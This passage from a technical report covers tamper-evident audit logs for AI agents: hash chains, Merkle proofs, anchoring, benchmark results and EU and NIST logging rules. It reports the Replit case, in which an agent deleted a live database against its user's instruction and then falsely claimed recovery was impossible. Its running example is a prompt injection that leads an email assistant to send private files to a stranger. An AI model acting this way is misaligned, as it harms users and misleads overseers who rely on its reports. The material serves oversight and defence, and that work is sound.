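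Microsoft did publish an entry for the 2026 Copilot flaw, which also required no action from customers, and cited transparency as the reason. The two cases show how much the public record depends on what an operator chooses to publish. Without Korman's report, outsiders would probably not have learned of the gap.

### Replit: an agent's account of its own actions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. He then got a message from the agent that the data could not be restored, but he restored it with the platform's rollback function.

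This was an accident with no attacker, so screening incoming text for injections would not have prevented it. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was text in the model's input, and the model could fail to follow it. A policy check that refused destructive commands on the live database would have applied regardless of what the model did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It also planned a mode where users could discuss changes with the agent without it making any. The separation is the stronger protection because it limits what the agent can reach when it makes a mistake.

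If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about recovery, a temporary loss could have become permanent. A model produces explanations of its actions the same way it produces any other text, and they can be wrong even when nobody has manipulated the model. If a user asks the email assistant whether it forwarded any files, the mail server's list of sent messages is much better evidence than the assistant's reply.

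## Cryptographic argument: what a tamper-evident log can prove

An ordinary log is a file or database table that any administrator of the server can rewrite. *Faster Yet Safer*, a paper on protecting system logs, cites a VMware Carbon Black survey in which 87% of respondents called log tampering a top tactic for evading detection.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) aim to detect changes to records because they consider it impractical to stop people from altering or destroying records in their own custody. Their argument assumes that nobody can find two different texts with the same hash and that nobody can forge a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check.

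### Chaining the entries

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. Software calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

hash*ⱼ* = H(hash*ⱼ*₋₁, entry*ⱼ*).

The table shows a chain for the attack on the email assistant. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones often have 64.

| Entry | Original hash | Recalculated hash after someone changes entry 3 |
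|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. The assistant reads a stranger's message | b04a | b04a |
| 3. The assistant searches the private files | 91f3 | 5d28 |
| 4. The assistant emails the files to the stranger | e6b7 | 0a9c |

Suppose an employee of the company that runs the assistant changes entry 3 to "searches the calendar" but not the stored hashes. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 5d28 for entry 3, where the log has 91f3. If the employee replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because entry 4's hash depends on entry 3's.

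The employee can also replace e6b7 with 0a9c, and then every check passes. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so whoever controls the server can rebuild the chain from the changed entry onwards. The change can then be detected only if someone has kept a copy of the old last hash, e6b7, where the employee can't alter it. Such a copy is called an anchor.

An anchor also exposes truncation, the removal of the most recent entries. Without entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 91f3 instead of e6b7. The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* includes truncation detection in its security requirement for logging schemes.

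An anchor protects only the entries written before it. If the company anchors its log every hour on the hour and the assistant forwards the files at 10:20, an intruder has until 11:00 to rewrite the entries recording this undetected. A failed check also doesn't identify who changed the log, and investigators need a separate copy of the log to recover the original entry.

### Keys that the server erases

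A server can protect its entries between anchors with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short code calculated from a text and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid one. But if the server always uses the same key, an intruder who takes over the server also gets the key and can produce valid MACs for a false history.

The remedy is to change the key after every entry and erase the old one. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a method that works roughly as follows, numbering the keys from 1:

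1. Before logging starts, the server shares a secret first key, *A*₁, with a separate trusted machine.
2. For each entry, the server extends the hash chain and calculates a MAC of the new hash with the current key.
3. The server hashes the current key to get the next one, *Aⱼ*₊₁ = H(*Aⱼ*), and permanently deletes the old key.

The trusted machine can calculate every key from *A*₁ and so check every code. An intruder who takes over after entry 4 finds only *A*₅. Hashing works in one direction, so the intruder can calculate *A*₆ and *A*₇ from *A*₅, but not *A*₄. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. It can also detect that the whole file has been deleted, because it holds the first key, which shows that a log should exist.

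If the intruder gains control before the server has erased *A*₄, entry 4 is unprotected, and it may be the entry that recorded the attack.

This protection of past entries is called forward integrity. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described it for audit logs in a 1997 technical report and returned to the subject in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). Schneier and Kelsey published a journal version of their method in 1999 as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. According to *Faster Yet Safer*, KennyLoggings, a newer system that protects logs inside an operating system's kernel, also hashes each key to make the next.

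In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the server also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the current MAC key and the entry's type. The trusted machine can release the encryption keys for selected entries, which lets the recipients read those entries but not change them. For example, the email company could let its support staff read entries about failed tool calls without showing them the contents of messages.

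All this protects an honest operator from a later intruder, but not a customer from a dishonest operator, who can keep a copy of *A*₁ from the start and forge any entry. The trusted machine could do the same, since it has all the keys. A server that always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine doesn't need to replace keys. Schneier and Kelsey say it can send each entry over as it is written.

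### Proving that one entry is in the log

Suppose a lawyer for the user whose files leaked has an anchor and wants proof that entry 4 belongs to the log. With a hash chain, the company has to supply the material for every later link up to the anchor. Crosby and Wallach put this at 800 MB for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, compared with 3 KB for their design based on a Merkle tree.

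A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. With eight entries, L1 is the hash of entry 1, N12 is the hash of L1 and L2 together, and the root hash depends on everything:

```
                      root
              /                  \
         N1234                    N5678
        /     \                  /     \
     N12       N34            N56       N78
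    /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4        L5   L6   L7   L8
```

To prove that entry 4 is included, the company sends the entry and three hashes: L3, N12 and N5678. The lawyer then does the following:

1. Hash entry 4 to get L4.
2. Hash L3 and L4 together to get N34.
3. Hash N12 and N34 together to get N1234.
4. Hash N1234 and N5678 together, and compare the result with the root hash in the anchor.

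If the two match, the entry is in the log and nobody has changed it since the anchor was made. A false entry would produce a different L4, so the company would have to find other hashes that led to the same root, which the first assumption rules out.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, are enough for 2²⁰ entries (slightly more than a million). *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, an implementation of such a log for agents that run on a user's own computer. Its proofs take 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

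The lawyer receives only hashes of the other seven entries, so the company can prove what happened to one user without handing over other people's mail. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds another layer of privacy. Its tree contains a short record of each event with a hash of its details. The details are stored separately and encrypted with a different key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys. But if the company loses the encrypted details, the tree can prove only that a record existed.

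An investigator may also ask for every entry of one kind, such as all outgoing emails, and the company could leave out an embarrassing one. Crosby and Wallach address this by labelling entries and including a summary of the labels in the hashes further up the tree. If the company skips a branch, the investigator can use the summary to check that the branch contains no outgoing emails. The same method lets a company delete old entries under an agreed policy and prove that it deleted nothing else. Both uses require the entries to be labelled correctly.

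### Proving that the log has only grown

An auditor who saved the root hash last week wants to know whether this week's log still contains last week's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had six entries then and has eight now. The old root was the hash of N1234 and N56. The company sends the auditor N1234, N56 and N78, and the auditor makes two comparisons:

- H(N1234, N56) should equal the saved root.
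- H(N1234, H(N56, N78)) should equal the new root.

If both comparisons match, the first six entries are the same in both logs. If someone had altered entry 3 in the meantime, N1234 would have changed, and no three hashes could satisfy both comparisons. After a successful check, the auditor needs to keep only the new root. For a log of *n* entries, a consistency proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million entries.

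The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the current design. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. If the operator later can't produce a proof of inclusion, whoever holds the timestamp has evidence of the failure. An email assistant's log could issue receipts in the same way, for instance to the mail server each time the assistant sends a message.

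These proofs are useful only if somebody requests and checks them. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the operator knows nobody will check an entry, the operator can tamper with it undetected, so the log is by definition not tamper-evident. A company that stores hashes for years but never verifies them gets little protection from the log.

### Two logs for two audiences

A dishonest operator might keep two logs. For example, the email company could show its customer a version in which the user approved the message to the stranger, and show its insurer a version without the approval. The two logs share their early entries, and each only appends entries after that, so every consistency proof the customer or the insurer requests will succeed.

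The customer and the insurer can detect the deception by comparing the signed root hashes they received. If the hashes differ for logs of the same length, the company's two signatures prove that it presented two histories. If the lengths differ, the customer and the insurer can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the company can't supply.

Somebody has to arrange this comparison. Laurie and colleagues call it "gossip" and leave it out of their specification, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible and that some auditor checks every signed root. Alternatively, the operator can publish its roots in a place where everyone sees the same ones.

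Outside witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness receives each new root, verifies that it extends the last one it signed, and adds its own signature. Customers accept only roots with enough signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and a root needs four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the company could get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least three witnesses signed both. With *n* witnesses and *q* required signatures, that minimum is 2*q* − *n*.

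Organisations can also act as witnesses for one another. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two servers exchange their latest hashes and each writes the other's into its own log. If someone then rewrites the earlier entries in one log, they no longer match the hash stored in the other. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) applies a similar idea to services that distrust each other. Some newer systems for agents lack such a safeguard. Zhang's PunkGo, for example, can export its roots but has no way to compare them outside the user's computer, so it can't yet expose a split view.

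### Whom each kind of anchor requires one to trust

An operator can anchor a log in several ways, which differ mainly in who would have to be dishonest or make a mistake for a false log to pass verification.

| Method | How it works | What one must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The device or service refuses to overwrite or delete entries | Whoever runs the storage, and its correct operation |
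| Signed digests | Someone signs a hash of the log at regular intervals | The holder of the signing key |
| Trusted timestamps | An outside authority signs the hash together with the time | The authority |
| Transparency log | A separate log holds the hash and can prove that it has only grown | That log's operator, or the witnesses who check it |
| Public blockchain | Many computers maintain a shared ledger that contains the hash | That the ledger stays available and nobody can reverse it |

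Of these, only write-once storage can keep entries from being deleted. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can do that, and suggest write-once discs or paper. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. But the protection depends on the equipment and the people who manage it, and Crosby and Wallach raise the same objection to commercial write-only appliances in their slides.

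Anyone relying on a log with signed digests has to trust whoever holds the signing key, because the key holder can sign a new digest for a rewritten log. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' cloud accounts, uses signed digests, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it relies on Amazon's honesty. That is reasonable when a customer is investigating its own staff, but not when the customer is in a dispute with Amazon.

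A trusted timestamp prevents the company from inventing a log after a complaint and passing it off as old, but the company can still prepare two logs in advance, have both timestamped, and later produce whichever is more convenient. A transparency log with witnesses can expose this if both versions have to appear in the same place.

How much of this an operator needs depends on who might dispute the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that anchors to a blockchain, but they write that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audit. If the email company suspects one of its support staff but not the people who manage its storage, an outside anchor adds little. Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept that two organisations with an agreed auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping authority cheaper and simpler.

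The log proves less when the operator is a party to the dispute. The email company controls the storage and the signing key, and if the user sues it over the leaked files, it has a reason to alter the record. It could write a new, consistent log to a new write-once disc. The user needs an anchor that the company can't change and that existed before the dispute began.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain provides this without the parties agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. They are right about the hash itself, but the parties still depend on the company in other ways. A verifier has to know which entries on the blockchain belong to the company's log, so the company must publish its identity there in advance. The company could delay an anchor after an awkward incident, and only someone watching for regular anchors would notice. The blockchain holds only hashes,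 so the parties must also arrange how to preserve and disclose the log entries.

A company with a few business customers could get much of the benefit of a blockchain by sending each customer a signed root hash every hour. The company can't alter the customers' copies, and its signature prevents customers from forging a root. Customers can also detect a split view by comparing the roots they received. A blockchain is more useful for a service with thousands of unconnected users, few of whom would keep such messages.

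Signatures may not stay secure for as long as some records have to last. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and they urge a faster move to those standards. The announcement is a good reason to plan for replacing a log's signatures, but not to assume that existing logs are unsafe. If someone learned to forge the log's signatures, a forged root would still differ from the true root that a witness had already stored, as long as the hash function remained secure.

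Laurie and colleagues don't allow a log to change its hash or signature algorithm partway through its life. To retire an algorithm, the operator freezes the log and starts a new one. An operator of an audit log could also record the frozen log's last root in the new log before the old algorithm fails, so that the old entries remain verifiable.

### False entries, missing entries and a captured server

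A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since the server logged it, but not that the entry was true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could insert garbage. For example, a tamper-evident log would have preserved the Replit agent's false statement that its user's database couldn't be restored.

The content and source of the log's entries therefore matter as much as the cryptography. Bindschaedler and colleagues log the model's proposed action separately from the command that actually ran and its result. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and versions. They also recommend that a record of human approval include the approver's signature for that specific action. If the email company's log contained only the words "user approved", it would not show whether the user had approved the action or the software had merely written the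 words.

Missing entries are harder to detect. Numbering the entries exposes a removed entry, but not an event that the software never logged, such as the file access missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness isn't a goal of their system. Zhang includes completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but only for actions that pass through its own permission checks, and if the checking software is correct.

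Independent records can reveal some omissions. If the mail server has sent 41 messages for the assistant and the log contains 40, one is missing. Receipts can also reveal omissions, but only of events that reached the log at least once. A more ambitious proposal is to run the software that passes on tool calls inside protected hardware, which can prove to outsiders that the software is a published, unmodified version. Outsiders would then rely on the hardware and the published code instead of the operator's word that every call went through the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that a stolen hardware key would defeat it.

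A successful prompt injection doesn't by itself give the attacker control of the log. The stranger's email manipulates the assistant's model, but separate software writes the log entries, and it will record the forwarded files accurately as long as the model can't alter or stop it. According to Zhang, PunkGo is designed to withstand an untrusted agent, but not someone with full administrator rights, who could stop the program and rebuild the entire tree. The tamper-evident record in CapSeal, the credential broker by Jin and colleagues, has the same limit. It is easier to keep the model separate from the logging software in an email assistant than in a programming agent, which may have permission to run commands on the machine that keeps the log.

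Once an attacker controls that machine, its new log entries are unreliable. Anchors and erased keys still protect the earlier entries, but an investigator has to work out when the attacker took control, and the log may be wrong about that. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an attacker could break in without leaving an entry, then write a convincing record of a fake attack hours later. The investigator would trust everything logged before the fake attack, including entries written when the attacker already controlled the machine.

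## Measurements of logging systems: tampering caught and delay added

A hash chain makes tampering detectable in principle, but a program that uses one may still miss some changes, slow the application or lose its newest entries in a crash. Researchers look for these problems by altering test logs, measuring how long each entry takes to write and crashing the system.

### Eight fields for each action

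The blockchain-anchored log that Bindschaedler and colleagues built is called Agent Flight Recorder. It creates one record for each action an agent takes, with eight fields:

| Field | What it holds | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Send the private files to an outside address |
| Policy evaluation | Which checks ran, their verdicts and the policy version | The recipient check, with the verdict "allow" |
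| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they were shown | Nobody |
| Execution | The exact call or command that ran | The request to the mail server |
| Effects | The result, change or error | The server accepted the message |
| Context provenance | The material the agent had read, with hashes | The stranger's message and the private files |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The versions of the assistant and its mail tool |
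| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

The context field would let an investigator connect the outgoing email to the stranger's message, as long as the application reports everything the model has read.

### Tampering at ten positions in a log

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding a layer to the previous one. Baseline is an ordinary text log. Schema adds the eight fields in a fixed binary format, Chain adds a hash chain, Merkle adds a hash tree for every batch of 100 events, and Full anchors the batches on a public blockchain.

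They generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions: eight spread through the log, plus the last two entries. The table shows at how many positions the software detected each kind of tampering. The software raised no false alarms.

| Tampering | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
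| Reorder entries | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork the history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. The resulting 90% detection rate depends on which positions were tested. If only the last of 10,000 entries could be changed or deleted undetected, testing every position would have given 99.99%. However, the newest entry may be the one that records the attack.

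Merkle batches protected the newest entry by storing the hashes of all 100 entries when a batch was complete. The test log's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so every entry was covered. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would still be waiting for their batch to fill, and the newest entry would presumably be as exposed as before.

The edits, deletions and reorderings were fairly crude, and the chain could catch them only because the test software didn't recalculate the later hashes. In the more realistic forks, a second recorder wrote a different continuation of the log with valid hashes throughout, and only a comparison with the anchored hashes exposed it. The perfect scores without anchoring therefore show that the checking code works, but not that it would stop a capable intruder.

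The same applies to *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a simpler system with a larger test. Its software detected all 2,000 changes made to a hash chain: 500 random edits, 500 reorderings, 500 deletions and 500 insertions. Each entry also stores its own hash, so the software can detect an edit to the last entry unless the intruder updates that hash too. But deleting the last entry of a plain chain leaves no trace in the chain, so the detection of every deletion suggests that the trials never deleted that entry, or that the software knew how many entries to expect. Nakrani leaves outside anchoring for future work.

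### Delay, storage and anchoring fees

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Schema | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| Chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that the full system takes about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event in total. That is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the ordinary text log. The hash chain accounts for most of the time, and the eight fields for most of the storage.

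The delay is longer at the end of each batch, which the median does not reflect. One event in 100 triggers building the tree and, in the full system, signing a blockchain transaction, which takes about 30 milliseconds. An operator could submit the transaction in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 real events from five sessions of a programming agent. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds.

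Blockchain fees depend on the number of batches. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each anchor needs by sending 100 transactions on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed prices. Each anchor came to about $0.0023 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6.89 on Ethereum itself. For 100,000 events, with one event per second, the totals are:

| Events per batch | Time between anchors | Low-cost network | Ethereum |
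|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

On the low-cost network, an operator can cut the time between anchors from 17 minutes to 10 seconds for about $23 per 100,000 events, so fees are unlikely to determine how often an operator anchors there. The prices are only illustrative because blockchain fees fluctuate.

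### Searching the log after an incident

Bindschaedler and colleagues also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the relevant entries. In a prompt-injection scenario, they looked for the safety check that had evaluated a dangerous action. A text search returned 79 entries, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013), while a search of the structured record for the check's name returned only the correct entry (1.0). When they looked for the agent that had delegated the action, the text search returned 13 entries, of which one was correct (0.077), and the structured search made no errors.

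The structured searches did equally well in all four configurations with the eight fields, including the one without any hashes. The improvement therefore comes from recording the right facts in separate fields, not from tamper evidence, and an operator could get it from an ordinary database. The comparison also favours the new system, because Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures, chose the searches and compared their fields with a keyword search instead of a mature logging product.

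### Confirming a record before or after it reaches the disk

Software often keeps new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk, and a power failure during that time erases the data. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines this problem for a log of policy decisions. If a check approves the assistant's request to send an email before the record is safely on disk, a crash in between can leave a sent email with no record. Moving the logging to a background task doesn't remove the gap, and neither does a cryptographic proof. Software can guarantee that the record will survive a crash only if it waits for the disk write to finish before it answers.

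Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, makes this explicit. It returns a signed receipt for each decision, with a field that says whether the record is durable. In buffered mode, the prototype answers while the record may still be in memory, and the field is false. In two other modes, which differ slightly in what they write, the field is true and the receipt goes out only after the operating system reports that the disk has the data. The median results with four requests in progress at a time were:

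| Mode | Delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed record in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record on disk | 16 ms | about 242 |

Signing a record and storing it in memory takes little time, but waiting for the disk makes each request more than 100 times slower. Requests spend much of the 16 milliseconds in a queue, because the prototype writes one record at a time to keep the records in order. At 242 records a second, each write takes about 4 milliseconds, and with four requests always in progress, each request waits for about four writes. Extra workers lengthen the queue without increasing capacity. Beshane measured about 4 milliseconds with one request at a time and 32 with eight, while the number of requests per second stayed almost the same.

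If a write fails, RuntimeGuard-AI stops accepting requests so that the log has no gap. After a restart, it discards an incomplete final record but rejects the log if it finds damage elsewhere or a missing sequence number. Loading and checking 100,000 records took about one second.

### Delaying the action or risking its record

For the email assistant, avoiding a 16-millisecond delay is a weak reason to risk losing a record. The user would hardly notice the delay because, according to Nakrani, model calls and document retrieval typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The log's capacity is also unlikely to be a problem. A service with a million requests a day averages about 12 a second. If each request produced one record, a log that accepts 242 records a second could handle peaks 20 times as high as that average.

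An assistant that may not act without a durable record has to stop when the log is unavailable, which is more disruptive than the added delay. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured this in Oathpost, a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. Oathpost adds each decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw induced 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection and a full disk. In 75-second runs with the database down for 20 seconds, about a quarter of requests got an error. But across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the log.

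Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they reached the disk and crashed it five times. The database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each crash. Every hash chain still passed its check, so Shaw could detect the loss only because the clients had kept their own records.

Waiting for the disk slowed Oathpost much less than it slowed RuntimeGuard-AI. Adding an entry took 12.9 milliseconds with the wait and 10.5 without it. The number of decisions per second one customer could get with acceptable delays barely changed, from 58.5 with the wait to 59.6 without it. Oathpost spent most of the time sending messages to the database and preparing the entry, while other entries for the same customer waited. An operator with a system like this would gain almost nothing by skipping the wait and risking lost records.

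The second or so of records lost in a random crash will usually describe harmless work. An attacker who can cause a crash may be able to time it, for example just after the assistant sends the files. Neither Beshane nor Shaw tested a deliberate crash, but the risk is a good reason to wait until the record is on disk before taking any irreversible action. A calendar search could go ahead while its record is still in memory. RuntimeGuard-AI uses one mode for a whole log, so an operator who wanted both modes would have to keep two logs.

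A record written before an action can't include the result. Shaw found 287 decisions in the log for which the client had received no answer, and another 4,548 that arrived after the two-second timeout in Oathpost's client software. In the strict setting, that software would have refused those calls, even if the log recorded "allow". An investigator therefore needs a second entry, written after the action, to know whether the email was sent. Agent Flight Recorder puts the intent and the effect in a single record, which can't be complete until the action is over.

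### Nitro: logging every file and network operation

An agent that runs commands can do things that its tool-call log describes only loosely. The operating system can log the resulting system calls, which are programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. There may be so many system calls that the logging software can't keep up and discards some.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system built for this kind of log. Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, Nitro uses a key to calculate a code for each entry, then replaces the key. It does this as soon as the system call occurs, so that an intruder can't alter entries unnoticed while they wait in memory. Each processor core has its own key, which lets the cores work in parallel. Nitro also shrinks the entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850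 for Linux's standard tool.

Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, and eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection. They also tried adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit. The table shows the share of log data lost in four of their seven stress tests:

| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit | eAudit with cryptography | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 1.9% | 35.7% | 0.4% |
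| Web server | 95.2% | 0.9% | 34.6% | 0.5% |
| Constant reading and writing | 98.0% | 4.9% | 52.1% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary software such as a web browser. The third column shows that adding cryptography to a fast logger can cause heavy losses unless the designers also change how it stores and moves entries.

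In tests based on two known attacks, each repeated 20 times, Nitro detected every alteration and identified the entries that were still genuine. Nitro saved an encrypted code with every entry in these tests. It normally saves codes only occasionally, so it would usually locate a change less precisely.

Nitro also gains speed by keeping signed entries in memory and passing them on for storage about once a second. It can do this because a later change to a signed entry is detectable, but a power failure could erase roughly the last second of the log. NoDrop, a system that finishes logging each event before the program continues, guarantees that it loses no events, but its overhead was on average more than 10 times Nitro's.

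These figures matter most to operators whose agents run programs, since an email assistant that makes a few tool calls per request doesn't produce logs at this rate. A system-call log also doesn't record the stranger's instructions. Zhang notes that logs at this level can't link an event to what the agent was trying to do, so investigators would still need a record like Agent Flight Recorder's.

### Artificial workloads and developers' own tests

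None of these teams measured a log in an LLM application serving real users. Agent Flight Recorder's workloads were synthetic except for the 38 replayed events, and RuntimeGuard-AI checked requests against one simple policy. Real records may be longer and arrive in bursts, which would affect both delay and loss.

Beshane, Shaw, and Bindschaedler and colleagues each ran their timing tests on a single computer, but in a data centre the log and the application may be on different machines. Shaw estimates that adding 3 milliseconds to each database exchange would roughly halve the number of decisions Oathpost could record for one customer. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange, the service delivered about one decision a second, with 30 requests arriving. An operator should therefore repeat the timing tests on its own network before relying on the published capacities.

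All the developers tested their own systems, and two of their accounts give reason for caution about such tests. Beshane built the second version of RuntimeGuard-AI because the released prototype of the first did not reproduce its published performance. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's action until a signed record of the decision is on disk. The system had passed its own audit, but while designing further experiments, Arslan found that it could count a person's approval of a payment of 100 towards a different request for 1,000,000. The audit had checked each decision separately, and each looked correct. The first repair could still be bypassed in five ways.

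A developer can make such tests more convincing by including a failure that the tests should catch, as Shaw did with the database that confirmed entries too early. Shaw did this only for missing decisions, not for duplicate or invented ones. Most of these developers have also published their code or data, which helps because outsiders can then repeat the tests.

These studies did not test the logs with real investigators. Bindschaedler and colleagues knew what they had planted and which field would reveal it, whereas someone investigating the email theft might begin with only a customer's complaint. A more informative test would give experienced investigators either an ordinary log or a structured one, without telling them what had happened, and measure how often and how quickly they found the cause.

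## Legal and technical rules for keeping logs

The logging rules set by regulators and standards bodies are not evidence that the required practices work. An operator could comply with several of the rules and still have a log that an administrator can rewrite unnoticed.

### The EU AI Act: which systems need logs

The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act has logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, if that use is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the uses, and medical devices as an example of the products.

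The logging duties depend on what an application is for, not on how much damage an injection could do. An assistant that only summarises mail would normally fall outside both lists, even if it can read every private file in a company, while software that screens CVs for a recruiter would normally be covered.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release, and to monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

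Article 12 does not explicitly require hashes, signatures or any other protection against later changes, so an ordinary database table could satisfy its wording. But Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and a regulator might argue that an easily altered log falls short of it.

### Six months, starting in 2027 or 2028

Two further articles set how long organisations must keep logs. Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Each is responsible only for logs under its control, so a company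 that rents a system should agree by contract who keeps which records.

Six months of logs can be too short to investigate an attack that nobody noticed at the time. Aim Security published the details of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 11 June 2025. A customer with six months of logs could then have searched back to 11 December 2024, only a few weeks before Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft. The logs would no longer have covered any earlier theft.

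None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products. The amendment's main reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

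Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider sells the first unit of a CV-screening product in October 2027, the logging duties won't apply to that unit or later units of the same type until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Providers of LLM applications often replace the underlying model, so how long their exemption lasts will depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant design change.

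Two logging standards may eventually settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that both had advanced but neither was final. The international draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, sets out common requirements for logging events in AI systems and also addresses security and privacy. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is listed with a publication date of 30 May 2027. If the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. Tamper evidence could therefore become normal practice without being written into the Act.

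### AU-9: protecting audit information

US federal agencies have a more direct rule in AU-9, *Protection of Audit Information*, from NIST's catalogue of security controls (Special Publication 800-53). It requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. Many private companies also use the catalogue, usually by choice or because a contract requires it.

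NIST assigns some of AU-9's optional enhancements to systems according to how much harm a security failure could do. Systems at the moderate and high impact levels must let only a small group of administrators manage the logs. Only high-impact systems must also store logs on a separate machine and use cryptography to protect their integrity. Write-once storage and a rule that two people must approve a deletion are not in the standard sets, but systems at any level can add them.

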